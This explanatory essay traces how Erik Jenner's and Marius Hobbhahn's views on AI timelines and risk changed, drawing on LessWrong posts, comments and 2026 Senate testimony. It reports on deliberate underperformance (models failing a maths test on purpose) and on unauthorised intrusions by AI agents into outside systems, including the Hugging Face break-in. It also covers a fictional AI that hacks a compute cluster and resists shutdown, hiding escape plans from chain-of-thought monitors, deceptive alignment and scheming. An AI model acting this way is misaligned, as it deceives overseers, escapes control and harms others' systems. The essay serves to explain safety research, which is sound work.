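# Marius Hobbhahn's changes of mind on AI, and Erik Jenner's LessWrong post about his own

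## Who wrote "How my views on AI have changed over the last 1.5 years", and what does it say?

Erik Jenner, an AI safety researcher, wrote *How my views on AI have changed over the last 1.5 years* in early 2024, about a year and a half into his PhD. It is a short post on LessWrong, an internet forum where many people who work on the risks of advanced AI publish notes and argue about them. Jenner listed how his views had changed since he started the PhD, first on the dangers of AI and then on which research was worth doing.

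Erik Jenner wrote the post, not Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Hobbhahn changed his mind on much the same subjects, but he recorded the changes across dated notes, reviews, comments and interviews. Jenner's list is a useful starting point because the two men worked in the same small field at the same time and Jenner gave his reasons in one post.

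### Authorship and date

The post is on Jenner's shortform page, the part of a LessWrong account for notes too brief or rough for full articles. Lawrence Chan, another safety researcher, borrowed the format in *How my views on AI(S) have changed over the last 5.5 years* and credited Jenner in his first line. None of Hobbhahn's LessWrong posts between June 2022 and February 2025 has the same title as Jenner's. The biographical details also suggest that Jenner wrote it, since the writer is an early PhD student who picks up ideas from people in Berkeley, and Hobbhahn was by then running Apollo.

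Chan mentions that Jenner began his PhD in 2022, and the Future of Life Institute's profile *Erik Jenner* lists him in the institute's 2022 fellowship class as an incoming student at the University of California, Berkeley. Counting eighteen months from the autumn of 2022 would put Jenner's post in the spring of 2024 or a little earlier. The five and a half years in Chan's title, which he counts from the autumn of 2018, lead to the same date. *The First Year of Apollo Research* (Apollo Research, 2024) gives 29 May 2024 as Apollo's first birthday, so Apollo already existed when Jenner posted and was probably less than a year old.

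Jenner came to the field from physics and a master's degree in AI at Amsterdam. Stuart Russell advised his PhD at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, says in its profile *Erik Jenner* that he joined Google DeepMind's AGI Safety & Alignment team in February 2025.

Hobbhahn is chief executive of Apollo, which runs evaluations, or evals, that test what a model can do or tends to do. Apollo has also worked on interpretability, research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. In January 2026, it announced that it would leave its non-profit sponsor and become a public benefit corporation, a company with a public mission alongside its commercial one (Apollo Research, 2026, *Apollo Research is becoming a PBC*). *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) describes the evidence on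 scheming that he gave to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026.

Both men use terms common in the field. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. A person's timelines are their estimates of when AI of a given ability will exist. Forecasters often summarize these with a median date, the year by which they think there is a 50% chance that such AI will exist. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI. People call it slow when it is fairly continuous, though "slow" is relative. Chan's test is whether the world economy will double within some four-year period.

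Apollo uses "scheming" to mean that an AI covertly pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Deceptive alignment is a narrower term for when a model has different goals from its trainers but behaves as they want because it expects to benefit.

### What Jenner changed his mind about: risk

Jenner ranked his experience of doing safety research first among the causes of his changes of mind, followed by reading, talking to people in Berkeley, and thinking some questions through. He thought the changes were probably smaller than those of the eighteen months before his PhD. He still identified with much of what he had written at the start, though parts of it now struck him as naive. He warned that he had given his reasons only briefly and might drop some points if challenged.

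His timelines had become slightly shorter, mostly because the trends had held. Scaling, which means improving models by making them larger and training them on more data, had kept working after GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 was about as impressive as he had expected. A slight change seems right, because a forecaster who sees roughly what he predicted can rule out scenarios in which progress stalls but has no reason to change his forecast much.

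Jenner had already believed in slow takeoff and was now more confident in it. It seemed increasingly clear to him that AIs would do a lot of useful work before any of them could take over the world. A commenter challenged this point, and Jenner partly conceded.

Jenner argues most fully for his change of mind about scheming by early TAI. He thought it a bit less likely than before that such systems would try to scheme, and pretty hard for them to succeed if their developers took reasonable care. Redwood Research, a safety group, strongly influenced the second judgement through its writing on AI control, which means safety measures designed to hold even if the model is working against the people who run it.

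Jenner's own argument is that the first AIs able to automate much research and development may well still need chain of thought, or written intermediate reasoning, to perform at their best. Developers can probably make escaping from the lab harder than doing helpful research. An AI that needs written reasoning for the research would then also need it to plan an escape, and people could read the plan. The AI might hide its plan through steganography, which conceals messages inside innocent-looking text, but Jenner's best guess was that this would be fairly unlikely at this level of ability, or else preventable.

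That argument depends on its first premise, to which he gave only "a decent chance", and on developers reading what the model writes. Jenner later worked on this problem, and MATS lists a paper on monitoring chains of thought among his work at Google DeepMind.

Jenner became less worried about early scheming but not much more optimistic overall, because he had begun to worry about other dangers instead. Labs might fail to adopt even simple safety measures, or people might use early TAI safely and then fail with a later, more capable system. He had never considered these outcomes unlikely, but he hadn't been thinking about them much.

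He had also stopped treating doom and utopia as the only two outcomes. He now gave much more probability to outcomes in between, such as an AI taking most of the universe but leaving people alive, or a small group of humans seizing power and running things somewhere between pretty badly and tolerably for everyone else. So "p(doom)", the single probability that people in the field like to ask each other for, is less useful than he used to think, because two people can give the same number and mean different futures.

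The last item on risk is an analogy between evolution and AI training. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans ended up caring about many other things, so training an AI toward one goal might likewise produce a system with a different goal. Jenner had never found this analogy convincing and now gave it a little less weight. He thought evolution provides much worse supervision than developers can during training, even if they can't look inside the model.

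### What he changed his mind about: research

Jenner began his PhD believing he was a poor fit for empirical work, but came to think this was mostly false. His projects had been mainly theoretical, with experiments as an afterthought, so he found the experiments less motivating and underrated his ability to do them.

Jenner also became less excited about theory and conceptual work, including deconfusion, the attempt to clarify basic concepts before building on them. He was most confident of this in his own case and only somewhat less keen on others doing such work, with an exception for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). He changed his mind mainly because he came to think such work tends to be less useful, or harder to do usefully, than he had believed, and less because his opinion of experiments had improved.

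Another entry on his shortform page shows how theory can disappoint. Jenner had been trying to define formally what it means to describe a computation at a higher level. In his setup, a computation moves through a series of memory states, and an abstraction groups those states into classes, dropping the differences within each class. The abstraction is complete if the current class determines the next one. He had asked whether there is always a unique smallest complete abstraction that keeps the information one cares about. There is, and he drafted a long post proving it.

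Then he noticed that if one cares only about the output, the result is trivial. A map that runs the rest of the computation from its current state and returns the answer is minimal by construction, but it explains nothing about the mechanism, so minimality alone could not be what makes an abstraction good. He later told a commenter that he was much less convinced than before that such minimal abstractions were useful for anything. Jenner does not connect this episode with his declining enthusiasm for theory, but it is consistent with it.

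He also changed his mind about what success would look like. At the start of his PhD, he expected that if things went well, someone would eventually have a plan for aligning AI (getting it to pursue what its developers intend) and would then only need to solve a lot of specific technical problems. By 2024, he found this a strange way to put it. His main guess for a good outcome was now that researchers would keep improving their techniques over a long period and so "stay ahead" of the systems they are trying to control.

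Jenner concluded that most people should do normal incremental work first and let ideas come with time, because few who set out to find an amazing new idea succeed. He advised junior researchers to work on things that seem broadly helpful and worry less about working backwards from how the world could be saved to what they should do this month. He added that "broadly helpful" still excludes most random topics, and that thinking hard about what to work on had served Redwood's research well. He also learned that research agendas develop far more messily than he had assumed from reading finished papers, which present the best possible case for a direction.

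In a separate shortform entry, Jenner raised a worry that went against his own new preferences. He wondered whether it was the wrong time for his current research, empirical work on interpretability and on mechanistic anomaly detection (spotting when a model reaches an output for unusual internal reasons). Future AI could probably do much of this work, and people might not strictly need it to use early AGI safely. If both are true, the work can wait until AI makes it easier. Researchers should meanwhile prefer less speculative safety techniques for early AGI, such as tests of control measures, or problems that matter for later systems and that AI will not soon help with.

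He then gave two reasons to give this argument less weight. Foundational work is hard to do without experiments to check it, and he did not much trust his own forecasts of which research AI would automate first. He therefore thought the argument should shift the mix of research somewhat, but not completely change it.

### The objection that he was fitting in

One commenter said that almost all of these updates are what one would predict of someone trying to get on better with "a nice social group" organised around AI risk. Jenner agreed about the direction, saying he had moved toward views common in academia and toward those of Paul Christiano, Redwood and people near them. He wrote that it is hard to tell from the direction alone whether good arguments, mere exposure or a subconscious wish to belong caused the change. He believed he had good reasons, including new data and what he had seen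 work in his own research, but thought exposure had probably played some part.

He thought he had also copied some of his earlier views from his circle. "We all die or we get utopia" had felt like accepted wisdom, and he could not remember thinking about it particularly hard. He did remember being surprised by a comment in which Christiano disputed that unaligned AI was overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone. He thought he was better placed after encountering both positions than when he had never considered the alternative.

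The commenter clarified that they meant Jenner was drifting toward belief in a world where it feels natural to work cheerfully with others on whatever might help a little, not that he was copying people. Incremental progress, a spectrum of outcomes and less interest in big ideas would all suit such a world. Jenner answered that his daily motivation came mostly from finding research fun, regardless of its effect on the future, and that his views had not made his work more enjoyable than it was at the start. He conceded that much gloomier views would at some point have made the work less rewarding.

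Nobody can settle this from a list of conclusions, but part of the list fits poorly with the objection. Jenner became more concerned about careless labs and about failures further in the future, which are not comforting conclusions, and his overall optimism barely changed.

Chan's list makes the social explanation harder to dismiss. Since 2018, he too had moved toward shorter timelines (from a median around 2050–60 to human-level AI probably by 2035), slower takeoff, a wider range of outcomes and more respect for experiments. A commenter told him that the average person in the Bay Area who works on existential risk had made nearly the same updates. Chan replied that this seemed right, at least in direction. People could have made these similar updates because they saw the same evidence or because they spent time with the same people.

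The two lists differ in places. Chan's probability of doom had fallen substantially, partly because he had more faith that people would act reasonably and that governments might slow AGI down. He used to think behavioural evaluations were basically useless for AGI, but had come to see tests for dangerous capabilities as a serious governance tool. Apollo was building such tests at the time.

### Could AI take over before it has automated ordinary work?

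The commenter who questioned slow takeoff asked how much useful work AIs would do before they could take over the world. Jenner imagined them automating most things that a remote human expert can do within a few days. He guessed that much machine-learning research might then go ten times faster, though some kinds that involve a lot of thinking and little coding might only double in speed. AIs able to do months of human work on their own scared him quite a bit more. He thought even those might not easily take over, but safety would depend much more on people using them very carefully.

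The commenter's answer relied on the difference between what AI can do and what it has actually automated. Putting AI to work across an economy is slow and tedious, and it requires labs to release their systems widely, which the commenter predicted they would not do. By the time AIs had automated most jobs that take a few days, they would already be able to do jobs that take several months, and to take over the world.

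Jenner conceded that he should have separated automating AI research inside labs from automating everything else. The first seemed much more likely to him because it needs no public release and faces no licensing rules, and because AI research is the work labs have the most reason to automate and are best placed to automate. Training runs also keep getting more expensive, while the effort of putting an existing model to work stays roughly constant. At some point, it becomes worthwhile to make that effort, try many more ideas and train the next model more efficiently.

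But he agreed that if AI research were the only thing automated, takeoff would be "pretty discontinuous in many ways". This qualifies the confidence he had expressed in the post. How much it matters depends on whether a lab that could earn hundreds of billions of dollars by automating other people's jobs would do so, or would forgo the money and build a stronger model. Jenner said he did not know which a lab would choose.

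Someone else asked whether many disaster scenarios require AGI to fit on a home computer with a single mid-range graphics card. Jenner didn't think so, though he granted that many forms of doom would be less likely if an AGI were confined to one giant data centre. He expected AGI to become less confined, because the computing power needed to train a model grows roughly as the square of the computing power needed to run it. As models grow, running one therefore takes a smaller fraction of the computing power used to train it.

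### His forecasts, and coding in late 2026

Jenner gave dates only when asked, and said he was making them up on the spot. His first forecast was about GitHub issues, which are written bug reports or feature requests on the site where programmers store and share code. He gave a 25% chance that, by the end of 2026, AI would be able to turn most issues into correct code changes, including issues that would take a human developer a few days with a lot of debugging. He gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do this by the end of 2028.

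From that point he gave a 25% chance that AI would take six months or less to automate nearly every economically important thing people do, and a 50% chance that it would take two years or less. Adding two years to 2028 gives his overall median for automating most things, the end of 2030. This addition is rough, because two medians do not in general sum to the median of the total, and when both delays have long tails the true median tends to be later. He also left out wars and deliberate slowdowns, which he thought would make the dates a bit later.

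A commenter whom Jenner elsewhere calls Johannes asked whether the dates were for AI's ability or its actual use, and would have accepted them only for ability. Jenner said he had mostly meant ability, in the fairly demanding sense that people know how to do the job with AI and need only apply it at scale. He expected the gap between ability and use to be small for software. In other fields, he thought inertia would weaken as the profits became obvious, and that regulation would seriously slow adoption only where there is already a lot of it, such as in medicine and driving.

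In September 2026, Hobbhahn published figures relevant to the first forecast. When asked to speed up the code that trains a small model, Anthropic's Claude made it 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. Claude was also leading 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

Neither number measures how well AI resolves GitHub issues, and speeding up one program is a narrower task than working for days in someone else's code. But Jenner picked the GitHub test because he thought it might be one of the first important parts of AI research that AI could mostly automate, and he expected AI to be significantly accelerating its own development at about that point. A model leads a quarter of a major lab's research, which suggests that the acceleration has begun. The early arrival that he gave a one-in-four chance now looks more accurate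 than his median of 2028.

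## When did Hobbhahn expect advanced AI, and why did his dates move?

Hobbhahn's timelines shortened by about a decade in thirteen months, while Jenner's became slightly shorter during his PhD. In November 2022, Hobbhahn's personal median for transformative AI was about 2041, and by December 2023 he was giving 2030 or earlier. In January 2025 he published a year-by-year forecast in which an AI replaces a top researcher at a leading lab in 2027. His reasons for the earlier dates included a mistake he had made about computer chips and the arguments of another forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose predictions were holding up better than his own.

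### The model he argued with

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a forecast of TAI known as "bio anchors", because it takes its estimates of computation from biology. The Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls it the landmark timelines forecast of the early 2020s. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train TAI, and in what year somebody could afford that much.

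She began with the human brain, which she put at about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, and guessed that a TAI model would need about ten times as many to run. Training a model takes far more computation than running it for a second, because it has to work through an enormous number of examples. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations in total. To estimate the total for TAI, Cotra used six anchors:

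- The lifetime anchor is the computation a human brain does while a person grows up.
- Three neural-network anchors start from the amount of data that a model of the right size should need. They differ in how long the model must act before it learns whether it did well, from seconds to years.
- The genome anchor sets the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, by the number of bytes in the human genome.
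- The evolution anchor is all the computation that animals' brains did over evolutionary history.

Cotra weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them, which gave her a spread of possible requirements. She then projected three trends: better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result, cheaper chips lower the price of computation, and companies spend more on it. The probability for a given year is the weighted share of the requirements that the best-funded project could meet by then. It passes 50% in about 2052.

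That is the year somebody could train TAI. Hobbhahn guessed that it might take up to four more years for somebody to engineer and train such a model and for the model to change the economy.

### What Hobbhahn changed

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Hobbhahn kept the structure of Cotra's model but changed its inputs. He thought the comparison with the brain overstated what advanced AI would require. A person learns from one lifetime of experience and can't split into copies that learn in parallel, so humans may need bigger brains than a system with more data would.

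He also expected algorithms to improve faster. He thought transformers, the design behind modern language models, were improving more quickly than the image-recognition models behind the usual estimates. Those estimates also left out specialised chips, the software that gets more out of them (which he called "software for hardware"), and AI's own contribution to AI research, such as finding faster ways to multiply matrices.

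He almost discarded the evolution anchor because the standard training method is much more efficient than evolution, and because developers can give a model human knowledge that was not available to evolution. He also almost discarded the genome anchor, because he found the step from bytes in a genome to parameters in a network implausible.

He expected chips to improve more slowly than Cotra expected, and this was his only change to the inputs that made the dates later. He wrote that he had collected his objections first and would have argued for longer timelines if the objections had supported them.

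| | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn's personal view | His adapted model | His aggressive version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years for algorithms to double in efficiency | 2–3.5 | 1.3–1.6 | 1.3–1.6 | 1–1.3 |
| Years for computation per dollar to double | 2.5 | 3 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Computation to run TAI, in powers of ten relative to the brain | +1 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Weight on the lifetime and short-horizon anchors | 25% | 40% | 34% | 56% |
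| Weight on the evolution and genome anchors | 20% | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| 10% chance by about | 2032 | 2028 | 2025 | before 2025 |
| 50% chance by about | 2052 | 2041 | 2036 | 2032 |
| 75% chance by about | 2085 | 2058 | 2052 | 2038 |

The third row shows how one input can move the date. Hobbhahn's adapted model lowers Cotra's +1 to −0.5, a cut of 1.5 powers of ten, or a factor of about 32, which is five doublings. With hardware doubling every 2.8 years and algorithms every 1.45 years (the middle of his range), there are 1/2.8 + 1/1.45, or about 1.05, doublings a year. If spending stays fixed, the cut therefore brings TAI forward by a little under five years.

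The true effect could be smaller, because Cotra's model also assumes that spending grows, so each doubling arrives sooner and the cut saves fewer years. It could also be larger, because a smaller model needs less training data. Jenner's rule of thumb is that training computation grows as the square of running computation. By that rule, the training requirement would fall by a factor of about 1,000, and the cut would save closer to ten years.

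Hobbhahn's personal median was five years later than his adapted model's. He had added time for wars, pandemics, economic crises and things nobody had thought of. He also found the arguments for both very short and much longer timelines convincing, and had no good way to choose between them.

### How the model did

Astral Codex Ten reports that in 2025 John Crox compared Cotra's bio anchors, and a later version by Tom Davidson, with data from Epoch, a research group where Hobbhahn had worked part-time. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation. Her big error was on algorithms. She put efficiency gains at about 30% a year, but the data showed efficiency tripling each year.

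Cotra had relied mainly on one paper about how much less compute it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. That was an easy target by then, and progress at the frontier was faster. She had acknowledged spending less time on this input than on the other main ones.

Hobbhahn had objected to the input that mattered most, and Astral Codex Ten credits him for it, while noting that he had two more years of data. But his correction was too small. A doubling time of 1.45 years means growth of about 60% a year, and even the middle of his aggressive range gives only about 80%, well short of a tripling.

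He had also complained that bio anchors was overconfident because it used single numbers instead of ranges for quantities like algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten suggests that if it had used ranges, a formal test of which inputs mattered most might have exposed the weak input.

When Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's version, it gave a date of 2030 for AGI. Hobbhahn had arrived at the same estimate by December 2023. The agreement gives both estimates some support, but neither can be confirmed yet.

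### How 2041 became 2030

Hobbhahn first recorded a change in early April 2023, in a note on *The next decades might be wild*. He had published that post in December 2022 as a story of what the world might look like if the median date for transformative AI were about 2036. He wrote in the note that the story was too slow and that many events he had set in the 2030s would probably happen before 2030. In his median world, an AI would effectively be running a large multinational company such as Google by then, even if a human kept the legal title.

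In December 2023, Hobbhahn added a note to his bio anchors post saying that even his aggressive version now seemed too conservative, and that his median was 2030 or earlier. In a review of the post, he also gave "substantial probability" to an AI that could automate most current jobs before 2026, which he had not done when he wrote the post.

In that last statement Hobbhahn, like Jenner, was forecasting what AI would be able to do rather than how it would be used. He also gave a probability, and a forecaster who gives events a 20% chance should expect four out of five not to happen. So the prediction didn't fail just because no such AI existed when 2026 began. That counts a little against him, though how much depends on a number he never gave.

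The fall from 2041 to 2030 also partly reflects a change in what he was forecasting. The 2041 figure was for TAI, which he defined by its economic effect. In an undated update to the same post, he gave 2030 or earlier as his median for AGI and said he was "mostly confused about TAI" because he held conflicting beliefs about how powerful AI would affect the economy. AGI can come years before an economic transformation, so his view of AI progress itself changed less than the eleven-year gap suggests. It still changed a lot, because he also said he had moved past the aggressive version of his forecast, whose median for TAI was 2032.

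One reason his dates moved was that he corrected a mistake about hardware. In 2022 he had concluded that chips were improving more slowly than Moore's law, the long-running trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. He had looked at performance on FP32, a format that stores each number in 32 bits. Machine learning mostly uses shorter, less precise formats, which chips process faster, and runs on tensor cores, parts of a chip built for multiplying matrices. When he and colleagues at Epoch included these, they found that AI hardware was improving faster than Moore's law. His earlier conclusion had been the only changed input that made his dates later, and without it, all the remaining changes made them earlier.

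The other reason he named was Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now runs a small nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. The two had discussed bio anchors and Davidson's model. Hobbhahn wrote that Kokotajlo's intuitions about timelines had been consistently better than his own or anyone else's he knew of, and that Kokotajlo's arguments had moved him significantly toward shorter timelines several times. Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* had also helped inspire the scenario.

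Hobbhahn said that Kokotajlo's arguments had influenced him, whereas Jenner was unsure how much his own circle had influenced him. Hobbhahn trusted Kokotajlo because events so far had followed Kokotajlo's predictions more closely than his own, which others could check. He added that the question was not yet settled.

### 2027, and what he has said since

*What's the short timeline plan?* (2025) contains Hobbhahn's most specific forecast. He wrote that short timelines were "plausible", and asked readers with longer ones to give them at least a 10% chance. But he also called the following dates his own medians:

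- In 2025, AI does machine-learning engineering tasks that take a person two to four hours.
- In 2026, it does eight-hour tasks and sometimes produces high-quality new research.
- In 2027, it can replace a top researcher at an AI lab with no loss of ability.
- In 2028, AI companies have between 10,000 and a million automated researchers.
- In 2029, it can fully automate more than 95% of the economically valuable tasks of 2024.
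- In 2030, billions of AIs with superhuman general abilities are at work in every part of society.

Most of these dates are for when AI will be able to do something, but the last is for when it will be deployed. Hobbhahn expected deployment to follow within a year of ability. Jenner had a similar rough median for automating most things but was more cautious about the step from ability to deployment.

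Hobbhahn gave three reasons. First, progress since GPT-2 had been faster than most people expected, and he saw no strong sign that scaling was bringing smaller gains. Second, AI companies were forecasting roughly the same dates. They had an incentive to exaggerate, but former employees, who had less of one, gave similar dates. Third, he saw no remaining fundamental obstacle. He had earlier given about a 30% chance that inference-time computation, which means letting a model think for longer before it answers, would present one. OpenAI's o1 and o3, models trained to reason at length, convinced him that it probably wouldn't.

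Tamay Besiroglu, who had commented on both of Hobbhahn's 2022 posts, argued that a hardware shortage might hold back AIs that were trying to improve themselves. Hobbhahn thought this possible, but found it plausible that better software alone could keep the improvement going. If Besiroglu is right, Hobbhahn's dates from 2028 onward are the most likely to be too early, because they depend on automated researchers making very fast progress.

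The entry for 2025 was about right. In an interview that 80,000 Hours published that December, Hobbhahn said companies were training models on tasks of an hour or two, "or maybe three in the longer cases". He had also thought an AI able to replace a top researcher might come as early as the end of 2025, but it did not.

Hobbhahn's position in 2026 is less precise. His LessWrong page lists twenty posts between the end of January 2025 and October 2026, and none of their titles gives a new date for AGI. The closest thing to an update is in *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, from April 2026, where he wrote "I think we are in a short timeline world" and added that people should take the possibility seriously even without full confidence.

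He also reported that, in his experience, models were much worse at conceptual work than their coding skill would suggest. They were bad at coming up with good ideas in the areas he could judge, such as scheming and evals, and seemed to produce some answer without trying hard for a good one. This bears on his 2027 forecast because a top researcher needs good ideas, and that was the ability models most obviously lacked. He expected models to improve rapidly with reinforcement learning if developers could find suitable tasks to train them on.

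Kokotajlo's published dates are now later than the ones Hobbhahn gave in January 2025. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches that milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) gave about a 50% chance that companies would automate all AI research and development by the end of 2028. That milestone is closer to Hobbhahn's AI researcher, and Kokotajlo's date for it is about a year later than Hobbhahn's. It is unknown whether Hobbhahn has moved in the same direction.

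### Checking his scenario against late 2026

*The next decades might be wild* allows a different test, because it describes events as well as dates. Hobbhahn said he had low confidence in the exact scenario, so a missed detail matters less than the order and pace of events. In a later review, he wrote that almost everything would take at most half as long as he had described. Four years have passed since he published the original post, so on the halved schedule the world should now look like what he described for the end of 2030.

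The original scenario's prediction about code has largely held, at least inside the leading labs. In the scenario, AI writes more than 90% of all code before 2030, and people give up close control of most of what they run. Kokotajlo told senators that AI already writes almost all the code at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI. The prediction was about code everywhere, so it hasn't been met yet, but these companies reached that level more than three years early.

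Hobbhahn also expected AI to make major breakthroughs before 2030 in fields including mathematics, physics and the life sciences. He gave the modest example of a physicist in 2029 who gets a useful insight from a specialised model with a carefully worded prompt. AI has already gone well beyond that in mathematics. Writing about his own testimony at the same hearing, Hobbhahn noted that an unreleased OpenAI model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof. His claims about medicine are harder to judge this early, since he expected most patients to benefit only in the 2030s.

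Jobs have changed more slowly, and the original story is fairly cautious about them. Before 2030 many jobs change completely, but programming is still a profession and perhaps 5% of companies are based mainly on AI. Machines replace plumbers and mechanics in the 2030s, once robots work reliably outside simulations. The situation in late 2026 is compatible with that version and looks less like the faster one from April 2023, in which an AI effectively runs a company like Google before 2030. Kokotajlo described the people at AI companies as managers with AI employees, and expected them to become more like a board of directors once AI research is automated. Hobbhahn's prediction of an AI chief executive still has three years to come true, but companies would have to let AI make decisions as well as carry out tasks.

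His forecast was most clearly too slow on AI agents breaking into real systems. In the scenario, people using AI as a tool do most of the hacking before 2030, and AIs start breaking into computers on their own in the 2030s. In one episode, a medical AI impatient with the pace of human scientists hacks a large cluster of processors to speed up its research.

*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without authorisation. Kokotajlo put their number at about a thousand and said they called themselves the "Swarm". *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) describes an earlier case from May, in which OpenAI agents hacked a German website and used it as a message board for each other. The problem extends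 beyond OpenAI. Written testimony by the president of METR, which studies what AI agents can do, covers patterns across the industry (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). On the halved schedule, the 2030s begin in the middle of 2026, so these break-ins happened almost exactly when that schedule would put them.

The fictional medical AI threatened the scientists who worked with it and resisted being switched off until people physically destroyed the facility. Nothing comparable appears in the accounts of the two OpenAI incidents.

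Hobbhahn also expected the public to lose interest in such events within days, which proved too pessimistic. Two months after the Hugging Face break-in, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI, and its chairman, Josh Hawley, asked why developers should not pay for the damage their systems cause. Liu writes that a legal group had sued OpenAI the day before, asking a California court to bar the company's agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious.

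## How did his account of the danger change?

In 2022, Hobbhahn feared an AI that would hide a bad goal until it was strong enough to act on it, but he did not explain how it would acquire that goal. By late 2024 he had an explanation that started from an acceptable goal and ordinary training. In January 2025, he wrote that he no longer expected a catastrophe to have one clear cause. He still listed a rogue AI among the dangers, along with war, misuse and seizures of power by companies or countries.

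### An AI with a hidden goal

In September 2022, Hobbhahn argued in *Why deceptive alignment matters for AGI safety* that almost every bad AI scenario either depends on deceptive alignment or gets worse with it. He borrowed his terms from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who contrasts deceptive models with "corrigibly aligned" ones. A corrigibly aligned model has also learned the wrong goal, but it has no reason to preserve that goal, so its developers can correct it once they notice the error.

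His main example was an AI that people ask to find a cure for a disease but that, "for some reason", wants to collect paperclips. If it collects them openly, people stop it and find out what went wrong in training. But if it knows what they want, it can pretend to work on the cure, gather resources supposedly for that work, and spend them on paperclips later.

Hobbhahn thought an early AGI would need this pretence because he expected abilities to grow in small steps. The first roughly human-level systems would be too weak to overpower humanity, so one could most plausibly cause a catastrophe by looking harmless while it gained power. The longer it waited, the more damage it could do. A sudden jump in ability would weaken this argument, since a strong enough AI has less reason to pretend.

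He also expected companies to neglect the problem. Ordinary faults annoy customers and cost money, so companies fix them, as OpenAI did when it used human ratings to make GPT-3 more useful. If an AI works well for years before it turns against people, its developer gets no such warning.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, called Hobbhahn's advice "actively harmful". He argued that the safest prediction about AGI is that it will bring surprises, and that solutions designed for one scenario will fail in others. He also guessed that Hobbhahn had previously lacked a realistic picture of how AI could be dangerous, and that deception was just the first problem Hobbhahn had met that trial and error would not fix.

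Hobbhahn said the guess was "fairly accurate". He admitted that he had used "deception" for everything from a model nobody understands to one that is actively hiding something. He also softened his title, in which he had originally told safety researchers to focus mostly on deceptive alignment. He still thought that other failures are worse when an AI conceals them, which is plausible but doesn't make deception the most likely failure.

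### Would a capable AI misunderstand its instructions?

A year later, Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023) gave a broader definition. Strategic deception means systematically trying to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome, and an AI is deceptively aligned when it has misaligned goals and uses strategic deception to achieve them. The AI does not need a single coherent goal. If it shares 80% of its designers' goals and deceives them about the rest, Apollo counts it as deceptively aligned in the remaining 20% of cases.

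The disease in the example was now cancer. A scientist AI asks for more computing power and more control over experiments, saying they will help it find a cure, but plans to use them to overpower its designers. Apollo did not explain where such a plan would come from, and left the question of why models become deceptive to later articles.

In the comments under *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment*, Hobbhahn said he expected capable models to "straightforwardly understand what we want", and so rarely to deceive people systematically by accident. But a model can understand what people want without pursuing it. One commenter suggested that chatbots might be aiming for high ratings, which would conflict with honesty once they knew more than the people rating them. Hobbhahn thought this was as likely as chatbots having learned to be helpful, harmless and honest, and said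 nobody had the evidence to decide between the two.

Another commenter worried that even an honest AI could fool itself, much as tobacco executives persuade themselves that their work is justified. Hobbhahn agreed that this was a problem but thought it much easier to solve than the problem of making AIs honest. He thought that if an AI openly held bad goals, people would probably give it less power or stop using it. He later became less sure that they would.

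### How an acceptable goal could lead to scheming

Hobbhahn took up the missing explanation in November 2024, in *Training AI agents to solve hard problems could lead to Scheming*. He now thought language models had made it much easier to state a goal. Someone can ask for a cure for cancer in ordinary words, and the model will interpret the request roughly as they meant it. That left the question of why an AI with an acceptable goal would drift toward an unacceptable one. He repeated the argument, with cancer as the example, when Robert Wiblin interviewed him on 19 September 2025.

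He began by arguing that companies will train AIs on work that takes days or weeks, because it is worth more than work that takes an hour and because many of the hoped-for benefits of advanced AI depend on solving problems that people can't. This premise is hard to dispute. *Misalignment and Catastrophe* (2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also starts from tasks on the scale of curing cancer. It reaches the stronger conclusion that AIs capable of such work will likely pursue unwanted goals and cause a catastrophe by default, even with significant countermeasures.

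Nobody knows how to cure cancer yet, so the AI has to learn as it works. Hobbhahn expects it to try many strategies and then train what it has learned back into itself, perhaps by choosing the data for its next round of training. The retraining is less certain, because an AI might keep its findings in written notes without changing its parameters. Notes would make drift easier to inspect but would not rule it out. Apollo pointed out in 2023 that an AI agent might develop stable long-term goals stored outside the model.

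The next premise is that if training rewards the AI for results, it also reinforces whatever helps produce them. Money, data, laboratory equipment and computing power help with almost any approach to cancer, so the AI is repeatedly rewarded for acquiring them. Hobbhahn expects it will eventually want them for their own sake.

This is the weakest step, because an AI could become very good at raising money without caring about money once the job is done, just as a builder who buys timber for every house does not usually come to want timber. Hobbhahn had some evidence that training can leave models with preferences nobody asked for, since Apollo had seen models fail a maths test on purpose to avoid losing their abilities. But he told 80,000 Hours that these were preferences rather than goals, and that the preferences were not very coherent. He expects longer training to sharpen them, but he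 has not observed this.

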